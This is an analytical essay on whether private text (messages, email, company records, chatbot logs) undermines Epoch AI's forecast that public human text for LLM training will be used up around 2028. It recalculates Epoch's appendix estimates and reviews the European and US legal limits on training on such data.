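# Private and proprietary data as an objection to Epoch AI's estimates of the stock of human text

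## What did Epoch count, and what does the objection say it left out?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly from text that people have written, and that text is finite. In 2022 Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI development, estimated how much of it exists and when developers will have used it all. A 2024 revision put the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and the median date of full use at 2028. Critics object that most of what people write never reaches the public web. It stays in private messages, company files and stored chatbot conversations, and they argue that a forecast that leaves it out will give too early a date.

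### Why larger models have needed more text

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the developer has the model predict each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm makes small changes to the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that later predictions are slightly better. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so developers can use almost any writing, and the web offered trillions of words of it. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), Epoch's summary of its revised estimate, gives the rule of thumb that one token is about 0.8 of an English word.

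More text lets a model learn finer patterns and handle more varied situations, according to Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026). Larger training runs also need more text. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations (FLOP). Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that, for a fixed amount of computation, the best model comes from using about 20 tokens per parameter, which researchers call compute-optimal training. Substituting D = 20N gives a computation of 0.3D², so the best dataset size grows with the square root of computation. A training run with a hundred times the computation therefore needs ten times as much text.

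Datasets have grown accordingly. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a few hundred billion tokens in 2020. Meta used 15 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024 and Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's running table, which now gives a growth rate of 3.7 times a year for language datasets. The table also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 23 trillion for the smaller model released with it. The larger number was probably calculated backward from training computation, and it would be unwise to rely on it. A more recent disclosure, which Willison (2026) reported in July, is 45 trillion tokens for Thinking Machines' model Inkling, including images, audio and video.

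### The 2022 estimate

In the first version of *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) divided language data into high and low quality. High-quality data meant text that had passed some test of usefulness: books, scientific papers, news, Wikipedia, and web pages that many readers had recommended. They estimated the amount of text in digitized books, scientific papers and public code, assumed that these would make up 30 to 50 percent of a good training set, and scaled up to about 9 trillion words. The largest dataset at the time already held 2 trillion. Because datasets were growing by more than 50 percent a year and the high-quality stock by only 4 or 5 percent, they forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. They expected low-quality data, roughly everything that users put online, to last until some time between 2030 and 2050.

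Even then, in the companion summary *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated only about a 20 percent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the scaling of models by 2040. They got this number by polling Epoch staff.

This first version, from 2022, included private text at the far upper end of its estimate for low-quality data, but not in the high-quality forecast that people remembered. The low-quality range ran from about 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words, and the top of it came from two theoretical models that Villalobos and colleagues said they trusted least. One of these started from all the words a person speaks or writes in a day and supposed that digital devices process between 0.5 and 50 percent of them, in phone calls, text messages and video meetings. Villalobos and colleagues thought a single rich company such as Google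 could very likely get 100 trillion words, and all the large technology companies together 1,000 trillion. Reaching 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort to record every message, call and meeting, which they described as "very far outside the Overton window", meaning well beyond what the public would accept.

### Why the date moved

That forecast was still in circulation in the spring of 2024. Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast* reported that Stanford's AI Index had repeated it, that it meant AI companies could run out of text within months, and that Epoch was about to publish a later date.

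Villalobos and colleagues attribute the change to two findings from 2023. Epoch had previously treated good training data as an even mix of web text and curated collections such as books and papers, which gave about 10 trillion tokens. The first finding was that carefully filtered web text alone can outperform the curated collections. Because the web is far larger than those collections, the estimate of the high-quality stock rose fivefold. The second was that developers can train on the same text several times with little loss, which increased the effective stock by a further factor of two to five. Multiplying the original 10 trillion by both factors gives 100 to 250 trillion tokens. The published figure, which comes from a new count, is a little higher but of the same order of magnitude.

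### The 2024 count

The new count begins with the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. To estimate its size, Villalobos and colleagues took 100 words with known frequencies in ordinary web text, looked up how many pages Google reported for each, and calculated the size of the whole index from those figures. For example, if a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million hits, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The median estimate across the 100 words was also 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

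An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so a page holds about 1,750 tokens. At that rate, 250 billion pages hold about 440 trillion tokens. The paper's central figure is 510 trillion, probably because it comes from a simulation over the whole range of inputs and not from the three middle values. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages from which most developers start, has 75 billion distinct addresses, which gives 131 trillion tokens at the same rate.

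| Stock | Trillion tokens | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | Pages in the free archive |
| Indexed web | 510 (95% interval 130 to 2,100) | Pages that Google lists |
| Whole web | 3,100 | The indexed web plus the deep web, which search engines cannot reach |
| Effective stock | about 300 (90% interval 100 to 1,000) | The indexed web after filtering, with reuse counted |

These estimates are uncertain. The Google interface that Epoch queried returns about twice as many hits as the ordinary search page for the same words, so using the search page would have roughly halved the estimate. If only 20 percent of the web is in English, rather than the 45 percent found in Common Crawl, the total could be up to 2.25 times larger.

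Epoch made two more adjustments to get from 510 trillion tokens to the effective stock. Most raw web text is duplicated or worthless for training, so Epoch assumed that between 10 and 40 percent survives filtering. Keeping a fifth leaves 102 trillion tokens, and training on those three or four times is worth about as much as training on 300 to 400 trillion tokens of fresh text. The extreme assumptions (a tenth kept and used twice, or two fifths kept and used five times) give 102 and 1,020 trillion. This range nearly matches the published interval, although that interval presumably also has to account for uncertainty about the number of pages.

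An outside estimate is consistent with Epoch's intermediate figure of about 100 trillion tokens of filtered text before reuse. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024), a blogger's attempt to add up all the text in the world, puts high-quality web text in all languages at 60 to 160 trillion tokens, though its author calls the reasoning behind that range extremely crude.

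### The forecast

Epoch then estimated when a single training run would use the whole effective stock (the full-use year). It combined two projections of dataset size. One continues the historical trend, in which datasets grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year according to the 2024 paper. The other derives the compute-optimal dataset size from the expected growth of computing power. Villalobos and colleagues say that there is enough text for a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which they expected some developer to reach in 2028. The formula given earlier supports this, since it gives about 410 trillion tokens and about 20 trillion parameters for a run of that size. The 80 percent interval for the full-use year is 2026 to 2032.

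The full-use year comes earlier if developers overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text than the compute-optimal ratio prescribes. They often do this because smaller models cost less to serve to customers. Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, had about 214 tokens per parameter, roughly eleven times the compute-optimal ratio. Overtraining by a factor of five moves the full-use year up to 2027. This is about what one would expect, because for the same amount of computation, overtraining by that factor multiplies the text needed by the square root of five, or about 2.2, which is close to one year's growth in the text used.

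Text, unlike fuel, can be reused, so the full stock remains available for every later model even after developers have trained on all of it. They can also keep enlarging their models on a fixed dataset for a while, with shrinking returns. Epoch expected other sources of data to make up much of the shortfall.

### The objection

Put as an argument, the private-data objection runs roughly as follows.

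Premise 1: Epoch's full-use year depends on the size of the stock of public text.

Premise 2: People and organizations have written a great deal of text that this stock leaves out, including private messages and e-mail, company records, and chatbot logs.

Premise 3: Developers can lawfully and practically train on a substantial share of that text.

Premise 4: A token of it improves a model about as much as a token of filtered web text.

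Conclusion: Developers have much more text to draw on than Epoch's forecast assumes, and the full-use year lies well after 2028.

The first premise is true by construction, and Epoch provides evidence for the second, since its estimate for the whole web is six times its estimate for the indexed web. The dispute is over whether developers may use the data and whether it would teach a model much, and the answers differ by kind of data. Private messages are plentiful, but it is doubtful whether developers may use them or whether small talk teaches a model much. The case for company records depends more on what the text contains. Developers already hold their chatbot logs, but a machine wrote part of every exchange.

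Epoch treated the three kinds of text differently. In an appendix to the 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on closed social platforms, in instant messages and in email, but excluded it from the effective stock. They gave no separate estimate for company records in the appendix. They mentioned messages that users send to chatbots in a sentence on learning from interaction with the real world, but gave no number. The objection that Epoch left text out therefore fits company records best.

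This objection often combines a claim about volume with a claim about content. *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), a proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, makes the claim about volume. It compares the few hundred terabytes in a large training set with the 180 to 200 zettabytes of data the world has digitized, which includes files of every sort, and concludes that AI has "an access problem rather than a scarcity problem". The claim about content is that private records hold knowledge the web lacks, however much text they contain. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue describes tacit knowledge and undocumented processes that exist only inside organizations or in people's heads, and argues that models are weakest where the web has little useful material. IFP also makes a version of this claim, reasoning that organizations keep checking the records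 they depend on, but it has specialized applications in mind.

Only the volume claim conflicts with Epoch's forecast. Someone can hold the content claim and accept every number in the 2024 paper, and willdepue does accept the 300 trillion tokens and the prospect of using them up. If a hospital's records would teach a model something that no web page can, developers have a reason to want them whether the full-use year is 2028 or 2040. Such records would change that year only if they contained a lot of text.

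### What Epoch said it was counting

The headline result in Epoch's 2024 summary is for "human-generated public text data". Villalobos and colleagues list what they excluded: images and video, AI-generated text, and private data such as instant messages. They thought non-public data was unlikely to be used at scale because of legal issues and because it is scattered across platforms whose owners compete. One may find these reasons weak, but Epoch stated and defended its choice to count only public text.

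People who repeat the result tend to drop the qualifier "public". The Associated Press story on the 2024 paper, O'Brien (2024), *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out*, correctly refers in its opening lines to companies exhausting "publicly available training data", but its headline is about running out of human-written text. Elon Musk claimed that "all human data for AI training has been exhausted". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* sets out to rebut both this claim and the statement by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the world has reached "peak data". The objection does refute Musk's claim, since a single private mailbox that no model has been trained on is a counterexample. Epoch never made that claim, and its later work distinguishes running out of data overall from running out of human-generated text. A footnote in Epoch AI's September 2025 report,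 *AI in 2030*, says that data overall is unlikely to run out by 2030, "although human-generated text might".

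## How much text lies outside the public web?

Most of the available numbers come from Appendix C of the 2024 revision, where Villalobos and colleagues calculated them from published user statistics. They warned that the platform figures are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Several results come out differently when recalculated from the inputs they printed. The recalculated figures below are not Epoch's.

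### Closed platforms

Closed platforms, such as Facebook, usually show little to anyone without an account. Facebook has about 3 billion users, who on average write one post and five comments a month. In a large sample, posts averaged 60 tokens and comments 26, so one user writes about 190 tokens a month and all users together write 6.8 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues rounded this up to 10 trillion. Facebook has had a similar number of users for about ten years, so they multiplied by ten to get 100 trillion tokens. The same method gave 8 trillion for Instagram and 17 trillion for Twitter. They added Reddit, which is public and appears in search engines, as a check.

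Epoch AI estimated the amount of text on the whole web by dividing each platform's text by its share of web traffic, which assumes that sites hold text in proportion to their visits. Facebook has 100 trillion tokens and 3.6 percent of traffic, so the estimate for the web is about 2,800 trillion tokens, which the appendix lists as 3,000 trillion. Epoch AI then took the geometric mean of the estimates from four platforms (the fourth root of their product), which keeps one very large estimate from dominating. The result is 760 trillion tokens.

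The recalculated columns here use only the inputs stated in the appendix. All amounts are in trillions of tokens.

| Platform | Epoch's stock | Recalculated stock | Traffic share | Epoch's web total | Recalculated web total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100 | 68 | 3.6% | 3,000 | 1,900 |
| Instagram | 8 | 4 | 1.5% | 580 | 280 |
| Twitter | 17 | 12 | 1.3% | 1,370 | 920 |
| Reddit | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.44% | 140 | 8 |
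| Geometric mean of all four | | | | 760 | 250 |
| Geometric mean without Reddit | | | | 1,340 | 790 |

All the recalculated stocks are lower than the published ones, and Reddit's is much lower. Sixty thousand posts of 48 tokens and 500,000 comments of 21 tokens make 13 million tokens a day, or about 5 billion a year, but Villalobos and colleagues give 75 billion. It is unclear whether the inputs or the total are wrong. Either way, Reddit does not belong in an average meant to describe closed platforms, and removing it raises Epoch's mean to 1,340 trillion. With the recalculated stocks, the mean for the other three platforms is 790 trillion. Epoch's 760 trillion is therefore about right, more or less by luck, because including Reddit offset the overstated stocks of the three closed platforms.

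A more serious problem is that the 760 trillion tokens are an estimate for the whole web, including the indexed pages, because the calculation divides by a share of all web traffic. Villalobos and colleagues nevertheless compare the figure with the indexed web as though it covered only the deep web. If the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens, only 250 trillion are left for everything behind a login. The calculation also assumes that text is proportional to traffic, which is doubtful because many people visit Google and YouTube to search or watch videos. Epoch directly estimated 125 trillion tokens of text on the three closed platforms and extrapolated the rest.

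Villalobos and colleagues also estimated the size of the whole web from the number of internet users. They put the text uploaded in 2024 at 180 to 500 trillion tokens, scaled that amount by the number of users in each other year, and added up the years to get 3,100 trillion, four times the other figure for the whole web. This is not an independent check, because the yearly amount comes from the platform statistics in Appendix C. The estimate also seems to depend mostly on Facebook, since dividing each platform's yearly output by its traffic share gives about 280 trillion tokens for Facebook and less than 120 trillion for each of the others. After subtracting the indexed web, the two methods leave between 250 and 2,600 trillion tokens for the deep web, and the evidence does not support a narrower range.

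### Private messages

In 2020, Meta's messaging apps processed 100 billion messages a day. A study of 6 million WhatsApp messages found an average length of 5.66 words. Villalobos and colleagues converted this to 4.5 tokens per message, which gives 165 trillion tokens a year, and estimated the accumulated stock at over a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens.

They appear to have converted words to tokens by multiplying by 0.8 words per token instead of dividing. Dividing 5.66 words by 0.8 gives about 7.1 tokens, while multiplying gives 4.5. The corrected flow is 258 trillion tokens a year, or about 2,600 trillion over ten years.

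This may still be too low, since it leaves out every messaging service that Meta does not own. A TechCrunch headline in the paper's bibliography gives the figure of 100 billion for WhatsApp alone. It could also be too high, because people sent fewer messages in the early 2010s than in 2020, and they delete messages or lose them with old phones. A stock of one to three quadrillion tokens seems reasonable, though much of it is encrypted on people's own devices.

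### Email

People and companies receive over 300 billion emails a day, or roughly 100 trillion a year. Most are advertisements, newsletters and other mass mailings, so Villalobos and colleagues assumed that only 10 percent are unique. They also assumed that a unique email has about 50 words, which is 62.5 tokens at 0.8 words per token. The 10 trillion unique emails a year would then contain about 625 trillion tokens.

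Epoch AI describes its estimate of 625 trillion tokens of email as the same order of magnitude as the stock of deep web text. But the email figure covers a single year, while the deep web figure covers all the text that has accumulated. Ten years of email at the same rate would contain about 6 quadrillion tokens, making it by far the largest body of text in the appendix.

People probably did not write that much. Thirty billion unique emails a day with 50 words each come to 1.5 trillion words, or almost 190 words a day for every person on Earth. Receipts, delivery notices and password resets count as unique because each has its own name and number, and they probably make up a large part of the 10 percent. Villalobos and colleagues call their assumption conservative, but it seems generous for human writing. If only 1 percent of emails contained new human writing, the flow would be about 60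 trillion tokens a year and the ten-year stock about 600 trillion. Lowering the share from 10 percent to 1 percent therefore removes more text from the estimate than the whole indexed web contains.

The paper's combined total also leaves out email. Villalobos and colleagues add the platforms, the messages and an upper estimate for the indexed web to reach 3 quadrillion tokens. In a later study of the limits to scaling, Epoch AI used the same number as the top of its range for text "if also accounting for private data". Including a decade of email, even at the lower rate, would raise that upper limit.

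### Company records

Appendix C has no separate figure for company records, but its email total includes work email. Villalobos and colleagues may have underestimated that total. In another appendix, which compares ways of splitting text into tokens, they measured 1,010 emails from Enron, the energy company whose correspondence became public after its collapse. These averaged 1,618 characters, or about 470 tokens, more than seven times the length assumed in Appendix C. Quoted replies and headers probably account for some of the difference.

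For the rest, one can at least estimate how much people could plausibly type at work. Suppose that between 300 million and 1 billion people write as part of their jobs, that each produces 500 to 1,000 words per working day, and that a year has 250 working days. They would write 38 to 250 trillion words a year, or about 50 to 300 trillion tokens. These inputs are guesses, and the result only gives a sense of scale. According to a footnote in the Epoch paper, 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would write 70 trillion words in a year. A billion office workers would match that by typing for about five minutes a day.

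Ten years of such writing would come to between 500 and 3,000 trillion tokens. The amount of usable text is probably well below the top of that range. The estimate includes work email that Appendix C has already counted, as well as many near-identical contracts, successive drafts and copied slides. Companies also discard a lot of text. Still, a figure small enough to ignore would be hard to defend. Company records are the largest gap in Epoch's treatment of non-public text, and they could be as large as the indexed web or several times larger.

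### Chatbot logs

The volume of ChatGPT's logs is easier to estimate because OpenAI, which runs the chatbot, has published usage figures. In mid-2025, more than 700 million people used ChatGPT each week and sent about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. Samaa TV reported that OpenAI gave a figure of more than 3 billion a day that August, including messages from business and education accounts.

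Newer message counts are harder to find. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape*, from mid-2026, still used the July 2025 figure. User counts are more current. ChatGPT reached 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to the Russian business news report *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (ПРАЙМ, 2026). At the 2025 rate of about 3.6 messages per weekly user per day, they would send 4.3 billion messages a day. The true number is probably higher, since people send 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

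The length of a message is much less certain. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected about 103,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through public links. User messages averaged 142 tokens and replies 1,230. People presumably share their longer and more successful conversations, so both averages may be higher than usual. The standard deviation for user messages was 1,192 tokens, more than eight times the mean, which suggests that a small number of very long messages contributed much of the text. The paper also lists average user message lengths of 70 tokens for LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations from a public test site, and 1,993 for WildChat, whose participants got free access in return for sharing their logs. The WildChat average cannot be typical of ChatGPT, because at 3.6 messages a day the average user would be submitting more than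 5,000 words daily.

At 70 to 142 tokens per message, ChatGPT's users enter 110 to 220 trillion tokens a year. If each user has entered text at the same rate since the launch in November 2022, rough user counts give a total of about 180 to 360 trillion tokens. This is close to Epoch's effective stock of public text, but the comparison favors the logs, because Epoch had already filtered the public text and allowed for its reuse. People also paste a lot of text into chatbots, and an article or a page of code copied from the web adds to the logs without adding to the world's stock of writing.

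The model's side of these conversations is far larger, at about 1,900 trillion tokens a year if each reply is 1,230 tokens. Users therefore write only a tenth of the text in their own logs, and counting whole logs as private human data would mostly count machine-written text. Software that calls OpenAI's models directly adds still more. ICTbusiness' *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time* gives more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or almost 8,000 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues noted that OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, but they treated model output as synthetic data and kept it separate from users' messages.

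### A million times more data?

None of these estimates is close to the million-fold ratio in IFP's proposal. The largest training set in its comparison, for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, is 180 terabytes. The proposal puts the world's data at 180 zettabytes, which is actually a billion times as much. OpenMined cites the same total to argue that AI has so far used less than 0.01 percent of all data.

Nearly all of the 180 zettabytes must be something other than human writing. If they were all text, at 4 bytes per token and 0.8 words per token, they would contain about 4.5 trillion words for each of the world's 8 billion people. Someone typing 40 words a minute without a break would need more than 200,000 years to write that much.

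Taking the high end for each kind of text gives an idea of how small the written part is:

| Kind of text | Yearly flow (trillion tokens) | High estimate of stock (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole web, open and closed | 180 to 500 | 3,100 |
| Private messages | 258 | 2,600 |
| Email | 60 to 625 | 6,250 |
| Company writing | 50 to 300 | 3,000 |
| Messages to ChatGPT | 110 to 220 | 360 |

The stocks add up to about 15,000 trillion tokens, with some double counting. That is 30 times Epoch's central estimate for the indexed web and about 500 times the 30 trillion tokens in the Llama 4 Behemoth training set. The text takes up 60 petabytes, or roughly one byte in every 3 million of IFP's 180 zettabytes. Even if these estimates are ten times too low, text makes up only about one byte in every 300,000. The ratio that matters for a language model is the stock of text to the size of the training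 set, which is in the hundreds or thousands.

Such totals usually come from the market research firm IDC, which in 2018 put the data "created, captured, or replicated" worldwide in a year at 33 zettabytes. That definition counts copies as new data, as well as recordings that nobody keeps. Villalobos and colleagues noted that IDC did not separate text from images and video. IFP does not separate them either, and its list of private data includes industrial sensor readings and financial transactions alongside health records and research data.

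Bytes are a poor measure for comparing text with video. Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds about 10 trillion seconds of video, and its central guess is that each second is worth 22 tokens of text, with a range of 2 to 290. At 5 megabits per second, a common rate for high-definition streaming, that video occupies about 6 exabytes. The same number of bytes of text would hold 1.6 million trillion tokens, but the video is worth 220 trillion by Epoch AI's conversion. A byte of text is therefore worth about 7,000 bytes of video. Most of a video file is fine visual detail, and consecutive frames usually look very similar.

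Sensor readings and scientific measurements can be even more repetitive. A thermometer that records a warehouse's temperature every second produces 86,400 readings a day, nearly all of them predictable from the one before. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that astronomy and genomics data would, at face value, amount to about a million trillion tokens, a thousand times their estimates for text, images and video. They didn't count this data because it is redundant and noisy. At most 0.4 percent of the human genome, for example, varies from person to person. Epoch AI later estimated that removing duplicates would shrink the petabytes of stored biological sequences to something like tens of trillions of tokens.

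## Can developers train on private text, and do they?

Epoch doubted that developers would use much private text, because of legal problems and divided ownership. It also called training on such text a grave violation of the privacy of users who never expected it. The privacy argument has held up well for private messages but not for chatbot conversations, which several developers now train on by default. Divided ownership matters less for social media and messages than Epoch suggested, and most for company records, which Epoch did not count.

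### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to any text that relates to an identifiable person. A company needs a lawful basis to train on such text. Consent is one, but many developers rely instead on "legitimate interest", which allows a company to use personal data without consent if it meets three conditions. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that the company must have a lawful and clearly defined interest, that it must need the data to pursue that interest, and that people's rights must not outweigh that interest.

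The last step depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. Regulators may consider whether the data was public, the person's relationship with the company, and which privacy settings the service offered. These factors weigh against using private messages, since people choose a private channel to limit who reads what they write.

A company also may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, and people have a right to object when the company relies on legitimate interest. The EDPB's consultation draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), applies these rules even to personal data on the open web. Messages have further protection under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which prohibits intercepting or storing them without the consent of both the sender and the recipient.

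Unlawful training on personal data can also make later use of the model unlawful. According to the EDPB, regulators decide this case by case if the model still contains personal data. If the developer can show that the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer covers its operation.

### The decisions on Meta

The best-documented case concerns public posts. In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead regulator in the EU, that it planned to train on content that adults had shared publicly on Facebook and Instagram. It paused the plan in June after the DPC raised concerns, and started training on 27 May 2025 with more safeguards. *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists these, including notices to all users, a simpler objection form, and measures to remove identifying details. Users could also keep their posts out by making them private, because "private posts are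 not in scope". Meta's announcement, *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), also excluded private messages with friends and family.

A German consumer organization asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training on users' public posts. The court refused on 23 May 2025, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) described its reasons as important for any company that wants to train on customer data. But those reasons would be difficult to extend to private text. The judges gave weight to the posts already being visible to anyone and findable through search engines, so training would rarely cause new social or professional harm. They found that users could have expected this use only for material posted from 26 June 2024, the start date Meta had first announced, although they did not stop Meta from using older posts. They also acknowledged that objecting does not protect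 people mentioned in someone else's posts. That problem would be worse with messages, because every conversation has at least two parties.

The decision was controversial even for public posts. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, it also covers sensitive information that users posted themselves, such as health data, and Germany's federal data protection commissioner called the decision "unbelievable". *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025), a law professor's critique, finds shortcomings in this judgment and in a second German one that also favored Meta. Both judgments came from interim proceedings, so neither court held a full trial.

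### A proposed change to the GDPR

European law may become more permissive. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the EU's member states had agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The position includes a new article stating that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. A draft from April had opposed such a clause, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

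The privacy group noyb argues that the clause would make nearly any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. noyb's *AI* (2026) warns that the clause would cover chats and social media posts from decades ago, including those of people who have never been customers of an AI company. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German account of the text, expects less to change. Companies would still have to weigh their interest against people's rights, as the legitimate-interest provision itself requires, and people would keep the right to object. KIberblick's reading seems more plausible, but noyb is right that the clause is not limited to public data.

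The treatment of sensitive data could matter more for private text. Under the Council's position, a training set could contain sensitive data, such as health information, only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers. Private messages contain so much sensitive data that a developer would struggle to call its presence incidental.

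None of this is law yet. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament agrees on its own position. KIberblick gives February 2027 as the expected date.

### Changing the terms in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so whether a company can train on its users' private text depends largely on what it has promised them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' information, then rewrote its privacy policy and rented out data it had already collected. In 2024 the FTC applied the same principle to AI in *AI (and other) Companies: Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive*, which warned against retroactive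 changes that let a company train on customers' data without telling them clearly.

The penalty can include deleting models trained on the data. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC required the photo app Everalbum to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. But a settlement binds only the company that signs it, and guidance is not law, so an American company still has considerable freedom to change its terms for future data if it gives clear notice. Messages and posts it has already collected are harder to use.

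### Messages that the platform cannot read

With end-to-end encryption, only the devices of the people in a conversation hold the keys to decrypt it, so the company delivering the messages cannot read them. WhatsApp has encrypted all personal messages this way since 2016, and Meta made it the default for personal chats on Messenger in December 2023. Signal and Apple's iMessage also use it. Meta announced in 2026 that it would withdraw optional encrypted chats from Instagram in May of that year. Ordinary Telegram chats, Gmail and most workplace messaging services do not use end-to-end encryption, so their operators can technically read the text.

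Because of end-to-end encryption, even Meta cannot read most of the messages in Epoch's total, a large share of which are sent on WhatsApp. Meta could change its software, but that would not decrypt messages already sent. Meta does receive what users share with its AI assistant when they ask it a question inside a chat.

Developers can sometimes train on encrypted or private text without collecting it, by doing part of the training on users' phones. Google does this for its Gboard keyboard. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty models that learned to predict the next word from what people typed. Each phone kept its text and sent Google changes to the model. But these models had only a few million parameters, and a phone could not hold or train a frontier model with hundreds of billions.

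### Chatbot logs

Chatbot logs are much easier to use. The developer already has them in readable form and writes the terms that users accept. The table compares the terms four companies had published by the end of 2025. Companies often change these terms.

| Company | Trains on consumer chats? | How users can stop it | How long it keeps consumer chats | Trains on business data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
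| OpenAI | Yes, by default | A setting | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days | Not by default |
| Anthropic | Yes, if the setting is on | The same setting | Up to 5 years with training on; otherwise up to 30 days after deletion | Not by default |
| Google | Yes, by default | Turning off saved activity | 18 months by default; up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers see | Not without permission |
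| Meta | Yes | An objection form in Europe; no general opt-out in the US | No fixed limit | Not on prompts sent through its Llama interface |

Anthropic had told consumers that it would not train on their chats unless they gave explicit permission or a safety review flagged the chats. In August 2025, it announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* that it would ask users of its free and individual paid plans whether it could train on their chats. Existing users had until 8 October to choose, and the training switch was on by default in the window that asked them. The change covered only new chats and old ones that a user resumed. This avoided the retroactive use that the FTC had warned about, but it left most of the accumulated logs unavailable for training.

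The same terms cover sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on those plans. GitHub adopted a similar policy in April 2026 for individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant. GitHub trains on their prompts, Copilot's suggestions and the surrounding code unless they opt out. Private company text can reach an AI developer through these sessions if an employee uses a personal account at work. Business plans exclude this training by default, and the companies with the most valuable code are presumably the most likely to buy them.

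Whether developers train on private text matters to people with unpublished work, as a recent dispute showed. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

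Taken literally, that answer is hard to reconcile with consumer terms that have allowed such training since 2025. Anthropic may have meant only the model or the conversations in question, but outsiders cannot check. A laboratory in the Copenhagen team's position now has good reason to opt out of training or keep its results out of chatbots. If many laboratories do so, the logs that developers are allowed to use will contain less of the expert material that makes private text attractive.

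### Rival owners and company records

Epoch's argument about fragmentation is weak for the platforms Epoch counted, because Meta, which trains its own models, already hosts most of their text. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, which hold most of the closed-platform text, and the apps that carried all the messages in Epoch's total. Twitter, now X, belongs to the same company as the chatbot Grok. Rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic cannot use this text, but law, encryption and its own promises restrict Meta more than competition does.

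Company records are fragmented. In IFP's proposal, Andrew Trask and Lacey Strahm count more than 360 million companies and explain why most would refuse to sell them. Once a buyer has a copy, the seller can no longer control who uses it or for what. Each buyer can also become a competing seller, which lowers the price of the next copy. Hospitals and banks have further reasons to refuse, because their records concern patients and customers who never agreed to the sale.

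The deals so far have mostly avoided this problem or been small. O'Brien reported that by 2024 developers were paying for access to Reddit forums and news archives, but much of that text was already on the public web. Forbes reported in 2026 that startups that were closing down had begun selling their internal chats and emails as training data. Once closed, these companies no longer have to worry about competitors. WIRED's *OpenAI Is Asking Contractors to Upload Work From Past Jobs* (2026) described contractors supplying real documents from earlier jobs after removing confidential details. OpenAI wanted these to evaluate AI agents, so they were not a large source of text for pretraining.

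A startup with 100 employees that lasts five years would leave roughly 156 million tokens of text if each employee wrote 1,000 words per working day, the top of the range used earlier for office writing. A developer would need to buy the archives of about 6,400 such companies to get one trillion tokens, and the largest training sets already contain tens of trillions. These purchases may be worthwhile for the skills models learn from the text, but they would not add much to the volume of training data.

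Many companies let AI systems read their records without allowing training on them. OpenMined gives the example of a ChatGPT feature that connects to an organization's Slack and Google Drive. When an employee asks a question, the model retrieves relevant documents, and their text goes into the prompt. The company gets most of the practical benefit while keeping its records out of the training data, so it has less incentive to let developers train on them.

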